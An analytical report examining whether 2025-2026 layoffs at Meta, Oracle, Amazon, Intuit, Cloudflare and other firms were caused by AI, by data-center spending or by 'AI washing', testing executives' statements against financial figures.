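Matthew Prince, the chief executive, also said that some team members had become "two, 10, even 100 times more productive", according to Clauday's *Cloudflare Cuts 1,100 Jobs and Calls It the Agentic Era*. Hundredfold gains can't have been common. If one employee in twenty had become 100 times as productive and nobody else had changed, average output per person would have risen about sixfold, but Cloudflare's revenue had grown by 34% in a year. A programmer may well finish a particular task a hundred times faster, but the company gains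 much less because people still have to decide what to build, test it and sell it.

Prince said Cloudflare spared salespeople with revenue targets and mostly cut staff who support others, because he thought those roles would not "drive companies going forward". In a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece, which Fortune (2026) discussed, he distinguished "builders" and "sellers" from "measurers" and expected AI to favor the first two.

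Dorsey, by contrast, claimed that fewer people could do the same work throughout Block. Prince's claim was partly a judgment about which work a company needs, with AI as the reason it could do without much of the rest. That left the office staff who supported Cloudflare's programmers and salespeople more exposed than the programmers, though people often assume that programmers have the most to fear from software that writes code.

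Later news fits that pattern. Prince said that Cloudflare would hire again in 2027. By late June, the company had enlarged its engineering team by 45%, according to the headline of a one-line link post, *Cloudflare cut 1,100 jobs and then grew its engineering team* (NewMaxx, 2026). The post gives neither a starting date nor a number of engineers, so the figure is uncertain. If it is roughly right, Cloudflare was replacing one kind of employee with another, much as Pinterest had said it planned to do, and its total headcount could recover even if the jobs it cut in May do not return.

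### Salesforce, Coinbase and Snap

Salesforce's claim concerned only customer support. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said he needed "less heads" after reducing the support workforce by 4,000 in 2025, as AI took over some of the work, according to Angelo. Support is a plausible place for AI to do this. Many customers ask the same questions, and a company can count how many the software answers without human help. It can also count how many customers come back with the same problem, which matters just as much, since an unhelpful chatbot can reduce calls by making people give up. The staffing reduction doesn't measure how well the software did the work.

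Like Block and Cloudflare, Salesforce sells AI products to other businesses. Companies that build such tools probably adopt them earlier and use them better than most, so they may have been the first to need fewer people. For the same reason, their experience is a poor guide to what a hospital or a furniture maker could do with the same software.

Coinbase and Snap each gave AI as one of several reasons for their cuts, so a count that attributes all of those cuts to AI will overstate how many the companies themselves blamed on it.

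Press coverage can make the reasons for layoffs even less clear. Kurtenbach's article on Block's AI layoffs also mentioned recent job cuts at UPS, Amazon, the chemical maker Dow and the *Washington Post*, without explaining any of them. A reader could easily have concluded that all five companies had replaced people with AI.

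## Companies that cut staff to pay for AI

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told a company meeting on April 30 that Meta was spending more on computing and so had less to spend on people. He said that getting staff to work more efficiently with AI "is not the thing that's driving layoffs". Jack Dorsey, by contrast, explained the layoffs at Block by saying that AI tools let fewer people do more work.

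Zuckerberg's explanation is easier to check than Dorsey's, because listed companies publish what they spend. The savings from Meta's layoffs could pay for only a very small part of its AI budget. The savings mattered more at Oracle, the database and cloud computing company, because it was short of cash.

### Meta's layoffs of May 20

Janelle Gale, Meta's chief people officer, announced in a memo on April 23 that the company would lay off about 10% of its staff on May 20 and close about 6,000 open roles. She made the announcement earlier than she wanted to because the news had leaked. Business Today's *'Letting go of meaningful contributors'* (2026) reprints the memo. Gale said the layoffs were meant to make Meta more efficient and offset its "other investments", and she did not mention any work that AI had taken over. Laid-off employees in the United States would receive 16 weeks of base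 pay, two more weeks for each year of service, and 18 months of health coverage.

At a meeting a week later, Zuckerberg said Meta had "two major cost centers", "compute infrastructure and people-oriented things", and that spending more on one left less for the other. He concluded that Meta had to "take down the size of the company somewhat", according to Paul, who covered the meeting for Reuters.

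Zuckerberg's account is fairly credible, because Meta develops AI and could have impressed investors by claiming that its tools had replaced 8,000 people. But he also had a reason to avoid that claim in front of employees. Meta was installing software on their computers that recorded keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI agents, and more than 1,000 of them signed a petition against it. They were unlikely to welcome the news that such agents were already taking their colleagues' jobs. Zuckerberg also hedged, adding that "we'll see how all this stuff trends".

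In a second memo, on May 18, Gale wrote that Meta would move 7,000 employees to new AI projects and eliminate some management roles, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document* (2026). Many departments had planned their new structures around AI and could now work in smaller teams. Two of the groups receiving transferred staff were building agents to do tasks that Meta's employees still did themselves. Although Zuckerberg had said that the layoffs had nothing to do with this reorganization, a department head who has just planned for smaller teams will probably use that plan to decide whom to let go. AI may therefore have influenced which people Meta laid off, even if the budget determined how many.

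The 8,000 layoffs and 7,000 transfers together affected nearly a fifth of Meta's 77,986 employees. The transferred employees kept their jobs, though many spoke of being "drafted". Closing the 6,000 open roles put nobody out of work. The Next Web's *Meta is cutting 8,000 jobs to pay for AI* (2026) adds those roles to the layoffs to get an "effective headcount reduction" of 14,000, but the plan could reduce Meta's actual headcount by only about 8,000.

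Meta also had reasons to cut staff that were unrelated to the price of chips. Its workforce had grown by 6%, or roughly 4,500 people, in 2025, so more than half of the layoffs reversed a year of hiring. It was also scaling back its work on virtual reality, and in January it had cut more than 1,000 jobs in Reality Labs, the division that works on it.

Meta carried out the layoffs on May 20. Zuckerberg told staff that "success isn't a given" in AI and that he expected no more company-wide layoffs in 2026, according to *Meta laid off 10% of its workforce* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Reuters had previously reported that Meta planned further deep cuts for the second half of the year.

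### What 8,000 jobs save

Analysts at the investment bank Evercore estimated that the layoffs would save Meta roughly $3 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta First Asked Employees to Work From Home*. That is about $375,000 per job, a plausible yearly cost for salary, stock and benefits at a company like Meta, so the estimate is presumably for a full year.

At the time, Meta planned capital spending of $125 billion to $145 billion for 2026. A saving of $3 billion is 2.1% to 2.4% of that.

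Even if each job cost $500,000 a year, the layoffs would save only $4 billion, or about 3% of capital spending. At Evercore's rate, the layoffs and the 6,000 unfilled roles together would save $5.25 billion, or about 4%, although that total includes money Meta had only planned to spend.

In January, Meta (2026) expected capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion. By the end of April, days after Gale's first memo, it had raised both ends of the range by $10 billion. That increase alone was more than three times what Evercore estimated the layoffs would save, so the savings could not have covered the cost of Meta's data centers.

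The layoffs could still have happened because of the data centers. A company subtracts salaries from its profit in the year it pays them, but it spreads the cost of a building or a chip over the years it uses them. If Meta spread $135 billion evenly over six years, the yearly charge would be $22.5 billion. A $3 billion saving would offset 13% of that charge, compared with about 2% of the full $135 billion. Meta had also told investors in January that its operating income, the profit from running the business, would be higher in 2026 than in 2025 despite the construction. That promise gave its executives a reason to look for even small savings.

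Cash was also about to get tighter. In the first quarter, Meta generated $32.2 billion from its operations and spent $19.8 billion on capital projects, leaving $12.4 billion of free cash flow (Meta, 2026). To reach its capital spending target for the year, it would have to spend $35 billion to $42 billion in each remaining quarter, more than its operations had just brought in. But it held $81 billion in cash and securities. Meta could have kept all 8,000 people and still built the data centers, so the layoffs reflected its priorities more than a shortage of money.

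Meta's saving in 2026 was also smaller than Evercore's figure, partly because of severance. An American employee with five years at Meta received 26 weeks' base pay, and only about 32 weeks of the year remained after May 20. Severance therefore offset most of what Meta saved on that employee's base pay in 2026, but not what it saved on stock.

Meta also spent part of its payroll saving on other employees, including new hires, whom Zuckerberg's contrast between computers and people leaves out. In October 2025, Meta warned that pay, particularly for AI specialists, would be the second-largest cause of its rising costs in 2026 (KPRC, 2025). According to The Next Web, Meta offered one engineer as much as $1.5 billion.

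Meta's later results show that the layoffs saved little compared with its other costs. In July, Meta (2026) again raised the low end of its capital spending forecast, to $130 billion, and reported $2.4 billion of legal charges for the second quarter, equal to four fifths of the estimated saving from the layoffs.

Meta's third-quarter revenue was $64.6 billion, up 26% from a year earlier, but its costs rose 68% to $51.6 billion and its operating income fell 37% (Meta, 2026). *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) attributes the pressure on profit to legal settlements as well as AI spending. If the layoffs saved $750 million that quarter, a quarter of Evercore's figure, costs would have risen about 71% without them instead of 68%. Zuckerberg said the investments were "paying off" and pointed to Muse Wonder, which he called Meta's first frontier model, meaning one that competes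 with the most capable AI systems.

### Oracle, which gave both reasons

Oracle needed money much more urgently than Meta did. It rents computing power to AI developers such as OpenAI and was borrowing heavily to build the data centers. On March 5, Reuters' *Oracle plans thousands of job cuts as data center costs rise* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Oracle was planning thousands of job cuts and that the expansion had caused a cash crunch. According to the abstract of Ford's Bloomberg article, *Oracle Plans Thousands of Job Cuts in Face of AI Cash Crunch* (2026), some of the cuts would affect roles that Oracle expected to need less because of AI.

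Five days later, Oracle (2026) made a similar claim itself in its quarterly results. It wrote that AI coding models let it "build more software in less time with fewer people", and that it was reorganizing its product developers into smaller groups. By the end of the month, it was laying off employees by email.

At first nobody outside Oracle knew how many employees it had cut. Entrepreneur cited a CNBC report of "thousands" and an estimate by analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen that cutting 20,000 to 30,000 people could add $8 billion to $10 billion to Oracle's free cash flow. The analysts were estimating the effect of a cut that size, not the number of people Oracle had laid off. In its April article on Meta, The Next Web stated as fact that Oracle had eliminated 20,000 to 30,000 employees in March.

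On June 22, Oracle's *Annual Report* (2026) put its workforce at about 141,000 at the end of May. Reuters' *Oracle workforce shrinks by about 21,000 employees amid AI adoption* (2026) compared this with about 162,000 a year earlier, a fall of 13%. The size of the spring round of layoffs remains unclear because this net change also reflects resignations, new hires and layoffs in the summer of 2025. It also includes jobs outside the United States, since almost two thirds of Oracle's remaining employees work abroad.

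In the same filing, Oracle wrote that its use of AI had "resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce". The Next Web (2026) praised the company's candor and said the filing "puts the substitution in writing". Oracle did attribute some job cuts to AI, but it didn't say how many. The sentence comes from a list of business risks, which companies write broadly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Just before it, Oracle listed other causes, including changes in management, products and strategy, acquisitions and poor performance.

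Elsewhere in the filing, Oracle came close to saying that the cuts helped pay for AI. It wrote that most of the restructuring was meant to support its cloud business and that spending on that business, including cloud infrastructure, had offset some of the savings. Oracle therefore gave both technology and money as reasons for the cuts, though it described the financial reason in accounting terms and referred to the cloud rather than AI.

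Ipsos finished polling two weeks before the filing, so respondents could not have known that Oracle's workforce had shrunk by 21,000 or that the company would attribute some of the reductions to AI in a legal document. They could, however, have read about the layoffs, the cash crunch and Oracle's March claim about coding.

Employing 21,000 fewer people would save Oracle roughly $4.6 billion a year, if each cost about $220,000. That cost per person is estimated from the $11.9 billion, including stock awards, that Oracle spent on research and development and on administration in the year to May. Oracle describes both as mainly staff costs, and about 54,000 people worked in those two areas at the end of the year. The true cost per person could be lower, because some of the money went on equipment and the departments may have been larger earlier in the year. Salespeople may cost more.

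| | Meta | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer employees | about 8,000 | about 21,000 |
| Assumed yearly cost of each | $375,000 | $220,000 |
| Estimated yearly saving | $3.0 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Capital spending | $125–145 billion (plan for 2026) | $55.7 billion (year to May 2026) |
| Saving as a share of capital spending | 2.1–2.4% | 8.3% |

TD Cowen's estimate implies a much higher saving of $333,000 to $400,000 per job. The analysts may have included savings other than pay, or expected Oracle to cut its most expensive staff. Even $10 billion would have covered less than a fifth of Oracle's capital spending that year.

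Still, the saving mattered more to Oracle than to Meta. Oracle reported in June that its operations had brought in $32.0 billion during the year, but that its free cash flow after capital spending was minus $23.7 billion. A saving of $4.6 billion would close about a fifth of that gap, or roughly cover Oracle's interest bill, which had risen 29% to $4.6 billion as the company borrowed more. Because Oracle depended on lenders, it had good reason to show them that it could cut costs. Its customers had also reduced the amount it had to raise by paying in advance for $75 billion of hardware or supplying it themselves.

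Savings from AI coding are harder to find in Oracle's accounts. Staff costs in research and development rose by $234 million in the year to May, after adjusting for exchange rates, even though Oracle said it could manage with fewer people there. The March layoffs came too late to reduce that year's staff costs by much, so the following year's accounts will be a better test.

On September 11, Oracle disclosed that it had set aside another $700 million for restructuring, and its next layoffs began on Monday, September 14 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Oracle told staff on Monday that Monday was their last working day*). The email to employees attributed the layoffs to "a broader organizational change". That phrase does not mention AI, so a strict count of AI-attributed layoffs would exclude this round unless Oracle linked it to AI elsewhere.

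For *Oracle Cuts Jobs Across Engineering, Sales, Customer Success*, Millward (2026) read dozens of LinkedIn posts by people who said they had lost their jobs at Oracle. They had worked in engineering, customer support and several product divisions, including the cloud infrastructure business that Oracle was spending heavily to expand. Hale (2026) reports in *Oracle lays off undisclosed number of employees in restructuring* that Oracle was still hiring for AI and data center roles.

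By then, spending on data centers far exceeded anything that layoffs could save. Stanciuc reports capital spending of $28.5 billion in the quarter before the September layoffs, up from $8.5 billion a year earlier, and a forecast of $90 billion to $95 billion for the year to May 2027. The estimated saving from cutting the 21,000 jobs is about 5% of that forecast.

### Atlassian, GitLab, Pinterest and Cisco

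Smaller companies also said they were moving money or people toward AI, but not all of them meant that they needed to save money. The figures for Atlassian, GitLab and Cisco come from poweredbyai.app's *The running list* (2026), a collection of technology layoffs from June, and those for Pinterest come from its January filing.

| Company | Announced in 2026 | Jobs | Share of staff | Stated reason |
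|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | January | not given | less than 15% | Move resources to AI-focused roles and products |
| Atlassian | March 11 | about 1,600 | 10% | "Rebalance" toward AI and sales to large companies |
| Cisco | May 14 | nearly 4,000 | about 5% | Realign resources around chips, optics, security and AI |
| GitLab | June 3 | about 350 | 14% | Pay for AI infrastructure and handle more traffic from AI |

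GitLab, whose software helps programmers store and manage code, is the clearest small example of a company cutting staff to pay for AI. It needed to rebuild its systems to handle heavy use by AI agents. It announced the layoffs on the day Ipsos began polling, though few respondents are likely to have heard about a cut of 350 jobs.

Atlassian, which makes project management software, said it was cutting 1,600 jobs both to shift its budget toward AI and because AI had reduced its need for some of the staff. Mike Cannon-Brookes, its chief executive, said that the company's approach was "not 'AI replaces people'", but that it would be "disingenuous" to deny that AI changed the skills it needed and the number of roles in some areas. His statement doesn't show how many jobs were cut for each reason.

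Cisco's finance chief, Mark Patterson, said the layoffs were "really not a savings-driven restructure." Unlike Meta, whose budget was strained by AI spending, Cisco had little reason to economize because of AI. It sells networking equipment to the companies that build the largest data centers, and Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that their orders had led it to expect more revenue. Like Pinterest's layoffs, Cisco's reflected a change in the kind of employee the company wanted. If Cisco hires as many people for chips and optics as it let go elsewhere, the total number of jobs will not fall, though that may make little difference to an engineer who lost a job working on an older product.

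### Why Microsoft's retirement offer was not a layoff

On the day of Gale's April memo, news broke that Microsoft was offering voluntary retirement to some US employees. About 8,750 people were eligible, or 7% of its US workforce, according to The American Bazaar (2026). The Next Web calls the program the first of its kind in Microsoft's 51 years. Fortune (2026) covered the offer alongside Meta's layoffs and described both companies as looking for savings while spending billions on data centers.

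Microsoft's employees could refuse the offer and keep their jobs, whereas in a layoff the employer decides who goes. Someone close to retirement who takes the money has not lost a job to AI in the sense that most people fear. The 8,750 figure is the number of people who could accept the offer, so the number who left because of it cannot be higher. Adding that figure to Meta's 8,000 would give nearly 17,000 layoffs, more than twice the real number.

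The offer can still reduce the number of jobs if Microsoft does not replace the people who leave, which would affect graduates hoping to work there more than the employees who chose to retire. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in the spring that the company had fewer employees than a year earlier and that she expected the number to keep falling.

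## Amazon and Intuit: cuts reported as AI-related that the companies explained differently

Intuit, the only company that Reuters named as an example in its poll story, denied that its layoffs were related to AI. Amazon's chief executive also said that AI had not driven the 14,000 corporate job cuts of October 2025, although he had predicted that June that it would shrink the company's office staff. Reporters linked both companies' cuts to AI anyway, and some made stronger claims than the memos they were summarizing.

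### Intuit's reasons for cutting 17% of its staff

Intuit makes the tax program TurboTax and the accounting program QuickBooks. On May 20, 2026, it announced it was cutting about 17% of its full-time workforce, or roughly 3,000 people. *Architecting Intuit for a new chapter of growth*, a memo to staff from chief executive Sasan Goodarzi (2026), began with three priorities: expanding Intuit's "AI-native platform", handling more of its customers' money, and winning more mid-sized businesses.

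Goodarzi then gave five reasons for the cuts. Too many layers of management had slowed the company down, and a simpler structure needed fewer people to coordinate between teams. Intuit wanted its staff in fewer places, so it was closing offices in Reno and Woodland Hills. It had almost finished combining TurboTax with Credit Karma, its personal finance service, which left some jobs duplicated. Finally, it was spending less on some products, including the email marketing service Mailchimp, to put more into the three priorities. He did not mention AI in any of these reasons. The last is connected to AI only because the AI platform is one of the priorities.

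On a call that afternoon, Deutsche Bank analyst Brad Zelnick asked how much of the restructuring came from AI efficiencies and a shift "from labor to tokens", the units of text by which AI developers charge. Goodarzi replied, "This was not about AI", according to Insider Monkey's *Intuit Inc. (NASDAQ:INTU) Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Intuit cuts 17% of its staff to focus on AI* (2026) attributes the line "None of it had to do with AI" to the same call, but the transcript does not contain it. eWeek's *Intuit Cuts 3,000 Jobs, Putting Spotlight on Tech’s AI Restructuring Wave* (2026) places the line in an interview on CNBC's *Mad Money*, which is probably correct.

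Goodarzi told the analysts that "a big chunk" of the savings would go to profit margins and earnings per share, and a smaller part to Intuit's fastest-growing businesses. If Intuit had needed the money for AI, as Meta did, it would have kept more of it. Intuit also spent $1.6 billion buying back shares in the quarter to April, more than twice as much as a year earlier.

Intuit's results support part of his explanation. Mailchimp's revenue fell slightly in that quarter, while revenue in the rest of its division rose 17%. Sandeep Aujla, the finance chief, said Mailchimp's cash flow was worth more to Intuit than a buyer was likely to pay for it, so the company had good reason to run it more cheaply. Combining two units also creates duplicate jobs, with or without AI. In *Intuit CFO on why the company is simplifying its structure* (Estrada, 2026), Aujla said the cuts reached all levels of management.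 He said project managers and business operations staff did valuable work, but a flatter company needed less of it.

### Reasons to doubt Intuit's denial

Goodarzi's own answer to Zelnick gives the best reason to doubt him. He said Intuit needed fewer product managers and designers, among others, "because of what is possible in terms of how fast you can build". He did not say what had made building faster, but AI coding tools are the obvious candidate. Moments earlier he had credited the AI tools that Intuit uses internally with "a lot of our efficiencies and margin expansion". An engineer who can turn an idea into a working version in an afternoon may not need a colleague to specify and design it first. If that is what Goodarzi meant, AI led to some of the job losses at Intuit, even if no software directly took over the work.

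He also said that the growing businesses needed little of the money because of "the productivity that we are seeing internally". Aujla similarly told the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by eWeek, that he wanted more employees dealing with customers and that the work was now "around managing agents" rather than managing people.

HRD America's *Intuit slashes staff, signs deals with Anthropic and Open AI* (2026) puts more weight on Intuit's multi-year partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI, and calls Intuit's memo less candid than Dorsey's explanation at Block. The partnerships are weak evidence that AI led to the cuts, because they bring the developers' models into Intuit's products and Intuit's features into Claude and ChatGPT. This affects what customers use but shows little about who does the work inside the company.

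Goodarzi had a commercial reason to play down AI. Intuit's shares had fallen 41% since the start of the year, and investors worried that AI would let customers do without traditional software. Saying that AI had let Intuit manage with 3,000 fewer people could have added to that worry. Constellation Research's *Intuit plots AI agent expansion in August with consumption model* (2026) instead gave him credit because he "didn't hide behind AI". The shares fell another 11% in after-hours trading, though a disappointing tax season may have mattered more than his comments on the layoffs.

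Intuit's previous large layoff, in July 2024, was more clearly related to AI, because the company cut about 1,800 people as part of a move toward the technology. Goodarzi wrote then, "We do not do layoffs to cut costs", and planned to hire about 1,800 others, mainly in engineering, product and customer-facing roles, according to Fortune (2024). But more than half of those who left had failed to meet performance expectations, so even that round was only partly about AI. Aujla contrasted the two rounds in 2026, telling analysts that this time most of the savings would go to profit.

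Intuit did not attribute its 2026 layoffs to AI. AI probably contributed to the loss of some product and design jobs, but Intuit has not said how many of the 3,000 job cuts this applies to.

### Amazon's explanations from June 2025 to January 2026

Amazon's case is harder because its executives talked about AI and jobs before, during and after the layoffs. In June 2025, chief executive Andy Jassy wrote to staff that generative AI and agents "should change the way our work is done", according to Verdict. He expected AI to reduce the corporate workforce over the next few years, according to the Associated Press report by Chapman (2025), *Amazon cuts 14,000 corporate jobs as spending on artificial intelligence accelerates*. He soon repeated the message on CNBC, predicting "fewer people doing some of the jobs that the technology actually starts to automate", Fortune (2025) reported. He announced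 no layoffs with these forecasts.

Amazon announced the first round on October 28, when Beth Galetti, its head of human resources, told staff in a message the company published that it would cut about 14,000 corporate roles. She described the cuts as a continuation of earlier work to reduce bureaucracy, remove layers and move resources to the company's "biggest bets". Expecting staff to ask why a company that was doing well would cut jobs, she wrote that AI was "the most transformative technology we've seen since the Internet" and let companies innovate much faster, so Amazon had to be leaner to keep up. She did not say that AI could do the work of the people who were leaving.

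Two days later, an analyst asked Jassy whether AI had made Amazon efficient enough to keep its headcount flat. According to Amazon's *AMZN Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), he said that the cuts were "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least". He attributed them to culture, saying that Amazon had grown so fast that it had added layers of management, which weakened the authority of the people doing the actual work. He ended, as Galetti had, by saying that the current change in technology made it important to be lean and move fast.

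Brian Olsavsky, the finance chief, mentioned the layoffs on that call only as a $1.8 billion severance charge. He also said that Amazon's capital spending would reach about $125 billion in 2025 and rise in 2026, and that the company would keep investing heavily in AI, but he did not link these plans to the layoffs.

Amazon spokesperson Kelly Nantel was slightly less categorical than Jassy. In a statement reproduced in techyes' *Amazon job layoffs 2025 ai*, she said AI was "not the reason behind the vast majority of reductions", but gave no details. Her statement leaves open the possibility that Amazon cut some jobs because of AI.

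On January 28, 2026, Galetti announced another 16,000 cuts in a message that did not mention AI (Amazon, 2026). She wrote that some teams had finished reorganizing in October while others had needed until January, and that Amazon did not plan to announce broad cuts every few months.

### How believable Amazon's account is

Amazon's history supports the claim about bureaucracy. FOX 13's *Amazon cuts 16,000 jobs across company in latest round of layoffs* (2026) reports that the company cut 27,000 jobs in 2023. Generative AI was then too new to have replaced office workers on that scale, and Amazon was already reversing its heavy pandemic hiring.

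Since March 2025, New York's form for reporting mass layoffs has included a checkbox for "technological innovation or automation", and the state asks any employer that ticks it to name the technology (National Law Review, 2026). HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) reports that more than 160 companies, including Amazon, had filed notices by early 2026 and that none had ticked the box. This is consistent with what Jassy told investors, but it is little extra evidence because employers fill in the form themselves. The checkbox also doesn't cover layoffs meant to free money for data centers.

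IBTimes UK's *Employees Speak Out* cites N. Lee Plumb, Amazon's head of "AI enablement", who lost his job in the January round and said that only five people at the company used its AI coding tool, Kiro, more than he did. The article argues that he would have been safe if AI were replacing workers. That does not follow, because a company could replace some staff with AI and still decide it no longer needed someone to promote the tools.

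Jassy's claim that money was not the motive is less convincing. Nickelsburg (2026), in *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees in major reduction of force*, reported that experts thought Amazon and other large technology companies were cutting jobs to free capital for data centers. In February, Amazon announced plans to invest $200 billion in 2026 (Technology Magazine, 2026). If each job cost between $220,000 and $375,000 a year, the figures used above for Oracle and Meta, cutting 30,000 jobs would save $6.6 billion to $11.3 billion a year. The actual savings may be lower, because the cuts were worldwide and pay is lower in many countries.

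That saving is 3% to 6% of the planned investment. But Amazon's free cash flow in the year to September 2025 was $14.8 billion, so the layoffs could have raised it by roughly half or more. Jassy may sincerely have cared more about layers of management, but he was deciding how many people to cut while the company's spare cash was shrinking relative to its planned spending.

His June forecast and his October denial can both be honest, since he had predicted what AI would do over several years and denied only that it was the cause "right now". The forecast could still have affected the size of the layoffs, because a company that expects to need fewer office workers in two years has less reason to keep people it already considers surplus.

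### How "focus on AI" became "because of AI"

Reuters reported on Intuit's memo on the morning of May 20, before Goodarzi's call with analysts and before Intuit had responded to its request for comment. Reuters wrote that the company was cutting jobs to streamline operations and sharpen its focus on "key bets including its AI efforts". The summary is defensible, but it names only one of the three priorities and leaves out most of the five reasons.

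Headlines have room for even less detail. PYMNTS's *Intuit to Cut 17% of Workforce in Shift Toward AI* and NDTV's *Intuit To Slash 17% Of Its Workforce*, which continues "To Sharpen Its Focus On AI", both omit the streamlining. Allwork.Space, a website about office work, republished the Reuters story as *Intuit To Cut 17% Of Workforce In Latest AI-Linked Tech Restructuring* (2026). Someone who read only these headlines would not have known about the management layers, the merger of TurboTax and Credit Karma, or Mailchimp, and could easily have concluded that AI was doing the work of 3,000 people.

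Some reporters treated Galetti's remarks about the pace of change as an explanation for Amazon's cuts. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amazon will cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in AI push* (2025) attributed the October cuts partly to Amazon's adoption of AI. Computer Weekly (2025) went further and wrongly reported that Galetti had "specified" that the company's AI investments prompted and enabled the cuts.

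In January, her message did not mention AI, and news reports gave different reasons for the cuts. The headline of Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Cut 16,000 Corporate Positions to Trim Bureaucracy* (2026) used the company's explanation, while the German broadcaster DW's Hallam (2026), in *Amazon cuts more corporate jobs in post-pandemic downsize*, emphasized the earlier hiring. FOX 13 wrote that Amazon had said it intended to use AI "to supplant corporate workers", apparently referring to Jassy's memo of the previous June. Reporters were right to remind readers of that memo, because what a chief executive said seven months earlier is still relevant when the company issues a denial. But Jassy had made a forecast about the whole workforce, and FOX 13 presented it as a plan in its report on one round of layoffs.

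Tables of layoffs can further blur the reasons for them by grouping every company under one heading. The Reuters table *Corporate America continues job cuts in 2026 in efficiency push* (Basil, 2026), published on the day of Amazon's announcement, listed ten companies. It gave AI as a reason for only three of them, Pinterest, Autodesk and Angi, which accounted for at most about 2,100 of the roughly 51,000 job cuts it counted. The largest entry was for up to 30,000 jobs at UPS, which was delivering fewer low-margin packages for Amazon. Another was for the closure of a pigment plant in China. Allwork.Space then republished the table under the headline *AI-Driven Efficiency Push Sparks Job Cuts Across Multiple U.S. Sectors* (2026).

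Basil's entry for Amazon described the 16,000 cuts only as part of a goal of trimming 30,000 corporate workers. By May, the Reuters table of AI-linked layoffs listed AI and efficiency as the reasons for the same cuts. Reuters' story on Intuit that month also named Amazon, Block and Pinterest among companies "blaming the layoffs on higher efficiencies brought on by AI".

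## The argument that AI was an excuse

Critics call it AI washing when an employer blames AI for job cuts it made for other reasons. Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI sells the technology, said in February 2026 that some companies were "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do" (Rogelberg, 2026). He added that AI was also displacing some workers and that he didn't know the proportions. Three days after Block announced its layoffs, Bloomberg Law reported the same suspicion about Dorsey in *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026).

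Others have gone further than Altman. Carl-Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the Oxford Internet Institute, told the *Financial Times* that he had seen no compelling evidence that these companies were automating much work. In the article, which The Irish Times (2026) republished in August, he said many announcements were meant to "impress" investors. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, did not find the big layoff announcements credible either. The research firm Oxford Economics suspected some employers of "trying to dress up layoffs as a good news story" when they had hired too many people, according to NewsNation's *AI isn't behind most layoffs*.

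Simon, one of these critics, still believes AI has caused much of the decline in hiring, because employers can recruit less when their workers get more done with it.

The argument that companies engaged in AI washing has three parts. First, companies needed to cut jobs because they had overhired or were doing badly. Second, admitting this would have embarrassed managers and worried investors, whereas citing AI made the cuts look like progress. Third, executives risked little by exaggerating, since outsiders can rarely tell what work software has taken over. If this is right, many companies would have cited AI whether or not it was the cause, and the Challenger count would mostly reflect trends in how companies explain layoffs.

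According to Fortune (2026), the research firm Forrester uses the term more broadly, to cover both false explanations and layoffs made too early in the hope of future gains from AI. But a bad forecast is different from a false explanation, and if Dorsey was wrong about how fast the tools would improve, he still gave his real reasons for the layoffs.

### Overhiring and weak results

Many of the companies had surplus staff. Dorsey admitted that Block had overhired, and Amazon blamed layers of management that it had added while growing. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said on a podcast in March that every large company was overstaffed by at least 25%, and many by 75%, and that AI had given them all a "silver bullet excuse" (Fortune, 2026).

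Andreessen's percentages are guesses, and as an investor in AI companies he has a reason to blame layoffs on something other than AI. But the percentages help show why his claim is hard to test. A company overstaffed by 75% employs 175 people to do the work of 100, so it could lay off 43% of them and still do the same work. Block laid off just over 40% of its staff and its results held up, which both Andreessen and Dorsey would predict.

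Overhiring explains the timing of the layoffs less well. The pandemic hiring boom was over by the end of 2022, and Amazon and Block had both made large cuts before the ones discussed here. Perhaps executives delayed the remaining cuts until AI tools were good enough to make the excuse believable. If so, AI would have affected when people lost their jobs even if it did none of their work.

Weak results and AI are also hard to separate as causes of layoffs at software companies. The Irish Times points out that many of the layoffs were at software firms whose shares had fallen in a sell-off triggered by AI. If investors sell a company's shares because they expect AI to replace its product, and the company cuts staff to protect its profits, its managers could truthfully blame either the falling shares or AI. The laid-off workers would have lost their jobs because of AI, even though the company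 had not replaced them with it.

Employers were also less reluctant to admit weakness than the argument assumes. In the first 11 months of 2025, they attributed about 245,000 job cuts to market and economic conditions and 55,000 to AI, according to figures from Oxford Economics in Fortune (2026). Oxford Economics used the comparison to show how small a part AI played, but it also shows that employers blamed poor conditions for more than four times as many cuts as they attributed to AI. In the first five months of 2026, when AI was the most common reason given, Challenger, Gray & Christmas still counted 69,645 cuts under market and economic conditions and 66,733 under closings.

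Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab, a research center, suggested that companies avoid blaming tariffs for job cuts because they fear the political consequences, according to Human Resources Director's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts*. A company that depends on the government's goodwill would be safer blaming AI.

### What investors made of it

The *Financial Times* examined whether companies' share prices rose when they attributed job cuts to AI. Fewer than half of the AI-related cuts announced over the previous year were followed by a higher share price the next day. Over the following 30 trading days, companies that cited AI trailed the Nasdaq, a stock index weighted toward technology, by almost 10%.

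Shares rise on roughly half of all trading days, so the next-day result suggests that citing AI made little difference on average. The 30-day result looks much worse, but it doesn't show that the announcements caused it. A software company whose shares were already falling would probably have trailed the Nasdaq whatever it said about its layoffs, and struggling companies are more likely to lay people off.

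Other evidence points to a weak effect. Mark Ma, who studies how technology changes business, examined hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US public companies over five years. He reports in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) that share prices reacted to the layoffs with an average change close to zero, and that the reaction was negative or negligible in more than half of the cases. CNBC followed 23 companies that had linked layoffs to AI and found 13 of them trading lower on May 15 than on the day of the announcement. That tally is consistent with no effect, since 23 coin tosses produce 13 or more heads about a third of the time, though Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026) took it to mean that investors had turned against such cuts.

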